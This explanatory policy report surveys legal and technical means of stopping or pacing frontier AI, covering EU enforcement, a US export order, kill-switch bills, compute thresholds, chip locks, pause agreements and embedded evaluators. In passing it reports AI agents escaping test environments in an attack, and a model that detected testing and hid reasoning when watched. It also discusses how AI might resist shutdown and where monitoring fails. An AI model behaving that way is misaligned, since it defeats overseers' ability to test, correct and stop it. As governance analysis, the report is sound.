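1. It sends the company a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model.
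3. It can require the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks in which the company offers binding commitments.
4. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has publicly taken only the first step, sending its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq, some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to the summer's escapes from test environments. The news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law. The Commission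 appears not to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December.

The power to demand access matters because the Commission previously had to ask. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it. The Commission still needs people who can test such models. It was adding 38 staff to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and in September it was still building its own secure test environments.

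The main gap in the European Commission's powers is that a company that withdrew a model from Europe could go on training and using it in California. The research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the Commission would have had no product to recall.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not mention.

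On 26 June, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after its first letter, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The department relied on export control law, which the government had previously applied to AI almost entirely through chips. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited:

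- A regulation on exports for military intelligence, which covers users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The order covered nearly all foreigners and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if those provisions cover the models, letting someone use a model may not count as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department's rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department has said that potential access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

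The Commerce Department could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rule on releases inside the country does not cover compiled software, even though engineers can also take that software apart to learn how it works.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He too doubted that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. No court appears to have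 settled the question.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

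People who object that governments would abuse a power to stop AI fear cases like this one. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's label as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein cites reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The letter set no standard that anyone could check the decision against, though none of this proves that officials acted in bad faith. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

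No federal statute expressly lets an official stop a training run because it is dangerous. The main sanctions law can reach some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

### California's "full shutdown" and the laws that followed

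California's legislature tried to fill part of this gap in August 2024 by passing SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to make sure it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy it controlled, including modified versions. It would also have had to write down in advance when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

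Under the bill, the state's attorney general could have sued and a court could have ordered the developer to act, but no official could have shut down a model directly. Developers could not have shut down copies outside their control, so the shutdown duty would have offered little protection once a company had published a model's weights for anyone to download.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that cost and size were poor guides to danger, because a smaller, specialised model might do as much harm. This objection applies to every threshold based on training compute. He also argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, which is similar to Green's criticism of human oversight rules. But a tested ability to shut a system down is useful even if the law covers too few systems.

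Later state laws require disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down. The reports would help a government decide when to order a stop, but the states would need another law to order one.

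### Three bills in Congress

Congress has several bills that would create an express federal power. They differ in who could stop what.

| Bill | Who decides | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident, such as a model evading shutdown or causing 10 deaths | The use of a large commercial model |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A frontier developer's work, including development |
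| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by passing the bill | None; the pause starts by law | Training, modifying and first releasing systems above 10²⁵ operations |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The Homeland Security secretary could order any of these steps after an incident, in proportion to the danger. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would have no access to companies' servers, so companies would carry out the orders themselves and officials would check afterwards that they had.

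A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the appeal would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. These rules favour speed over accuracy, which makes sense when an AI system is attacking a power grid but would be hard on a company in a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

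Defying an order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so its revenue would exceed even the maximum fine. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which is a stronger threat.

The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which increased support for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outsiders, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill's definition of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) requires a controlled environment. Even then, the bill would not cover an unreleased model. The secretary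 could widen the definitions by rule each year.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering such cases. The version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would also examine the risks of models that a company uses only internally. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under voluntary arrangements, outside evaluators have no way to trigger such an order.

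The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the bill would also ban AI systems from building AI.

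None of the three had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, is reworking the bill and may proceed without the other. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

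### Why governments can control chips

Unlike software, the chips that train the largest models are hard to copy or hide, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that persuaded these three companies to cooperate could influence most of the world's new supply. China is building its own supply chain, so this influence may shrink.

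Large data centres are also hard to conceal. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, needs about 140 megawatts, including cooling. That is more power than 100,000 average American homes use. The operator has to arrange the supply with a power company, and the buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

Local governments already restrict data centres for other reasons. In November 2026 American voters passed dozens of ballot measures against data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Concern about electricity, water and land drives much of this opposition. Refusing a building permit limits future capacity, but it cannot stop a training run at an existing site, and the developer may build elsewhere.

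### The compute pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine several earlier proposals into a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They prefer this to waiting for a model to fail a safety test, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but a regulator can measure it before the model exists.

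A threshold in FLOP, which limits the total number of calculations in a training run, is easy to confuse with one in FLOP per second, which limits how fast a cluster of chips can work. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them reach the cluster threshold. In practice a training run might use 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. The time needed to reach a threshold is

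days = threshold / (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 chips need 29 days and 1,000 chips need 289. The full cluster of 100,000 chips needs only 2.9 days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss the entire run.

To prevent this, the pause button would control the chips as well as the run. At a large data centre, the process might look like this:

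1. A global registry lists the chips, and a record of each sale shows who has owned them.
2. The data centre's operator checks who its customers are and what they need the chips for, much as a bank does before it opens an account.
3. Before a run starts, the operator needs a licence. A limit built into the hardware stops any run that reaches the threshold.
4. Inspectors compare the registry with the chips on site and audit the records of past runs.
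5. If they find a violation, the regulator fines the operator or seizes the chips.

The proposal compares this to income tax. Employers withhold tax before they pay wages, which prevents most evasion, and auditors later look for the rest. Governments would back these controls with limits on chip exports and, if necessary, on chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, especially those that need new hardware, are not ready, and that the political will does not yet exist. The system would also need an international agreement, which the next section covers.

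### What a fixed threshold misses

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by about 65% a year. The table starts with a model that takes exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

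| Years later | FLOP needed for an equally capable model | H100 chips needed to train it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | about 9,600 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | about 3,400 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²³ | about 430 |

If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵, a developer could stay just below it in the third year and still train a model that would originally have needed more than 20 times as much compute. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the regulator would have to lower the threshold every year, which would bring in more companies and eventually universities.

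Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold using broad tests of models' abilities. When a new model needed less compute to match an earlier one, the panel would lower the threshold, leaving a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and the Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust its threshold every year. These revisions could keep a threshold useful for longer, but not indefinitely, because if a dangerous model eventually took only a few hundred chips to train, a regulator would have to monitor a very large number of chip owners.

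A developer can also avoid a limit on individual sites by splitting its chips among several. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days if they worked together as efficiently as one site with 10,000 chips. In practice they would be slower because the chips have to keep exchanging results between sites, though researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. A legal threshold based on the whole training run's compute would still apply, and the registry should show that one company controls all ten sites.

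That depends on accurate records of ownership, and recent experience with export controls is not encouraging. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put the company on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Until it issued an interim rule that month, Commerce had also left open a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. If officials need a year or more to investigate one large buyer, they are unlikely to catch a run that takes a month.

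Progress that comes from running models is even harder to restrict with a training limit. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each answer. Companies also run models to write training material and carry out research, as Anthropic does with tens of thousands of agents at a time. If a law banned training above 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use all its chips to run agents that looked for better algorithms, and train a far better model as soon as the ban ended. Governments could prevent this by limiting the total computing power available for AI, but this would also affect hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the models.

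### Limits built into the chip

Inspectors cannot watch every chip, so some proposals would build enforcement of the rules into the chips. Some of these mechanisms are much closer to use than others.

| Mechanism | How it works | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip answers a signed message, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Early commercial use |
| Expiring licence | The chip stops or slows down when its licence runs out, unless it receives a new one | Similar locks exist in other products; unproven against an owner who can open the chip |
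| Fixed set | The chip exchanges data at full speed only with a set group of others | Design proposal |
| Cap on operations | The chip counts its calculations and stops at a limit | Research |
| Model locking | The chip runs only approved models | Research |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the secret key that signs the reply. A trusted server in Singapore can therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere near Singapore, but not what the chip is doing.

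Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, another chip-tracking measure, want to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill. Both measures aim to keep chips away from China rather than to pause AI, but a pause would need the same records of chip locations.

If every chip needed a new licence each month, a government could stop a run by refusing to renew the licences, even if the chips had been smuggled abroad. But the owner has the chip in a laboratory and may have years to break the lock. Makers of game consoles have long used similar locks, and hobbyists have broken many of them. A hostile government would have far more money and expertise than those hobbyists.

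Fixed sets are aimed at large clusters and don't require counting anything. The chips in a group of, say, 64 could communicate with each other at full speed, but the group's connection to the outside would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. A business could still run a finished model on the group. As training methods come to need less communication, the permitted connection would have to become slower, until it began to interfere with ordinary work.

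Mechanisms that need new hardware cannot control the chips already in use. Suppose the world's total AI computing power doubles every year, old chips keep running, and every new chip from today contains a working lock. Locked chips would then provide half the total after one year, three-quarters after two, and 90% after about three years and four months. A government that expects to need the locks in 2030 therefore has to settle their design now. It could still shut older data centres by ordinary means, such as inspections or cutting their power.

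### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to use such locks in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. His first choice was to make people who use, deploy and develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time.

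Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received three new signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one country's or company's chips running while stopping the rest. If any body withheld its signature, all the industrial chips would stop within a week. Consumer computers would keep running, which is one reason he aims for less than 100%.

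Buterin gives several reasons for this design:

- One or two years could be worth far more than usual if people treated them as an emergency and prepared.
- The ability to pause costs developers little until someone uses it.
- Limits on hardware keep working when AI methods change, since the abilities of each new kind of AI have depended heavily on compute.
- Leaving out consumer devices avoids putting a government switch in every laptop, and aiming for less than 100% avoids having to coerce small countries.
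- A lock that treats all chips alike makes it hard to exempt the military, as an ordinary law probably would.

A cut of this size would greatly slow the largest training runs. A company with 100,000 H100 chips needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With a tenth of its computing power it would need about 290 days, and with a hundredth almost eight years. The soft pause's main advantage over a training threshold is that it would also slow the running of models, so research agents could not simply take over the idle chips.

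Better algorithms would gradually weaken the pause. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, after two years the company could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the operations. With a tenth of its computing power, that would take about 36 days. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than this because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the calculation shows why Buterin presents the pause as a way to buy time. A later section covers the problem of overhang, including what happens to the unused chips when the pause ends.

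### Who holds the switch

A switch for most of the world's AI would be tempting to misuse. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule prevents the selective use that critics saw in the Fable 5 order, since nobody could turn off only a political opponent's chips. But because the chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, any one body can stop them all. If each body had a 2% chance a year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as blackmail or a takeover by a hostile government, and these risks were independent, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be nearly 6% a year.

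If two signatures were enough to keep the chips running, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. But two bodies would then have to agree to stop the chips in a real emergency, and one government with influence over two of them could block the stop. The best rule depends on whether people fear a wrongful stop more than a failure to stop. Buterin's design favours stopping, which suits someone who expects the emergency to be worse than a few weeks without industrial AI.

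Attackers might also target the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring such a switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. This is a real danger if hospitals, airports and power companies depend on AI, because an enemy who could trigger the switch could disrupt them all without attacking each one. Some design choices reduce this danger. Signatures that work for every chip are hard to block because they can spread through many public channels, and a weekly deadline gives people several days to repair a fault. An enemy trying to keep chips running during a pause would need the key of every body that had stopped signing, so a pause is harder to defeat if all three bodies stop signing.

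The AI Kill Switch Act has more safeguards for essential services. The secretary would have to consider whether the required measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The secretary could also require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, so a hospital could keep a system it had used safely for years while the newest model was off. Buterin's lock cannot spare that older system, because an exemption for hospitals would also need rules to stop developers from renting the hospitals' chips. Under the lock, the hospital would need another backup, such as staff who can work without AI.

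All of these stops also depend on the AI system not resisting them, which is a reason to use the switch early and to place it outside the systems it controls.

Governments can build and test most of these powers without halting AI development. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, made this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he described an off-switch as the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop, and said that building one does not mean shutting down all AI development. A government could practise by shutting down one data centre for a day, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. It would learn how long the order took to arrive, which services failed, and whether the chips had stopped.

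## Agreements to slow down together

Even a government that could stop its AI companies might not want to, for fear that companies abroad would carry on. Companies have the same worry about their rivals. Proposals for a joint slowdown try to remove this worry by having every side slow down at once and letting each check that the others are doing so.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose two rival companies or countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how well A does, and the second how well B does. The numbers are invented.

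| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to American AI companies.

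Their behaviour in late 2026 fits the table fairly well. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that a company that waits can lose investors and its best researchers as well as customers.

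Two changes can make slowing down worthwhile, and one is verification. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a side that races in secret, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A side that cheats then gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 1.6, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement once the chance of detection exceeds one in three.

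The other change is in how dangerous the two sides think racing is. Suppose racing, by one side or both, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that both would rate at −6. Racing alone then averages 2. It stops being the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%.

| Outcome | A's result in the original game | With 80% detection | With a 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
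| A races, B slows | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |

In the last two columns, A does best by slowing if B slows, and by racing if B races. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A needs much less trust in B when there are inspectors, and should slow down if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that B will. With only the shared fear of disaster, A should slow down only if it puts that chance above 44%, because it has no protection if it is wrong about B.

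Fear also prevents a race only if both sides feel it. A government that put the risk at 5% would still race. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks. The game shows why restraint depends on evaluation. But the evaluations are far from precise. In September, Paul Christiano estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, though he called such figures subjective, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In this example, a 4% risk would justify racing alone, but a 15% risk wouldn't.

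### From the six-month letter to a speed limit

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter to ask every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. One signatory, Elon Musk, founded his own AI company that year. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, so each company still had an incentive to keep training in case its rivals did.

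Amodei did not sign. The Banyan Hill investment newsletter *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm* quotes his later explanation that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He wrote that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reports. It wanted the option to exist but did not ask anyone to use it yet. On 28 July, employees of the competing companies took the same position in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

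More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement probably drew such broad support partly because it commits nobody to anything. Still, some signatories could have slowed their own companies and said publicly that they needed the government's help to do it.

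OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further, saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies adopted shared safety standards.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

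1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. By December only the evaluators had made much progress.

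Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. In the third, he covered remedies ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now to build the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down more sharply later. He does not expect technical obstacles to slow development for them. In his second lecture, which BetaKit covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said there was no evidence that progress would slow by itself within four years.

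Christiano's most specific advice is to pause algorithmic progress until companies can protect their models' weights and their research secrets, as Patel (2026) summarises it in *Paul Christiano*. A company may want to hold back a very powerful model because it seems unsafe. If thieves can take the model, or the method for making it, the company has to choose between releasing a dangerous model and falling behind a less careful rival that has the same one. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), quotes Christiano as seeing "a good chance" of such a leak or theft. Better security would therefore make a later slowdown less risky, with or without an agreement. No company appears to have stopped its algorithmic research by early December.

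In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further. Under the speed limit, a new model that advances the frontier could not help with research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

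The length of the wait matters a great deal. In the earlier example, where each generation takes half as long as the one before, the fifth takes about three weeks. Adding 90 days would stretch that to nearly four months, but adding 14 days only to about five weeks. Both figures assume that research stops during the wait, but the previous model may keep working, which would make the real effect smaller.

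Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar replied the same evening that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of Amodei's programme but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate for the systems it is racing to build.

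### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by detecting whether a company is keeping its promise to go slowly, which its competitors can't see from outside.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would not meet the standard in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

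METR, a non-profit, is a more independent choice. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools close to those of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

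OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, because the evaluators get only what each assessment needs.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
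| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What staff tell the evaluators | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

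Both evaluators may explain how removals affect their reports. The last row may matter most. If an employee tells Apollo that a safety test was skipped, Apollo has a lead. But if OpenAI declines to confirm the claim and no record exists, Apollo cannot publish it and can disclose only that OpenAI declined.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

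Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners. The earlier figures support his objection. If six people did nothing but read transcripts, at ten minutes per transcript, they would get through 1,440 a week, or about one in every 35,000 to 70,000 that Anthropic's agents produce. That is still far more than Anthropic's automatic review sends to people. A good sample of transcripts can reveal a common fault, but it would probably miss a rare one or one that somebody had hidden.

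A pacing agreement is easier to police if it limits observable activities than if it requires companies to wait until a model is safe. Six people could check from records whether a company has started a large training run, or has let a new model do research before its waiting period ended. It is much harder to judge whether a model is safe enough for the company to proceed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

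### A treaty that bans large training runs

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people knew how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. People could keep using existing AI systems.

**Limits on training.** The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

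**Monitoring of chips.** Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check its use. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. Countries would enforce the ban through their own criminal laws, interviews with researchers, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

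A country that suspected a violation could demand an inspection. If that failed, members could enforce the agreement with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres.

The ban on research is the part most open to abuse. Officials would have to decide which ideas to forbid, and a method that makes medical software cheaper to train could also make a dangerous model cheaper to train. The threat of force is meant to deter cheating, but a country might also attack because of a mistaken report. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

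### Keeping everyone two years from danger

Another design, published shortly before the US–China summit of September 2026, takes its central idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal capped Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that, if Iran broke the agreement, it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. This interval, called *breakout time*, is meant to give inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to respond.

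For AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it can recursively improve itself without people, or help someone attack the public with a biological weapon. The proposal aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years.

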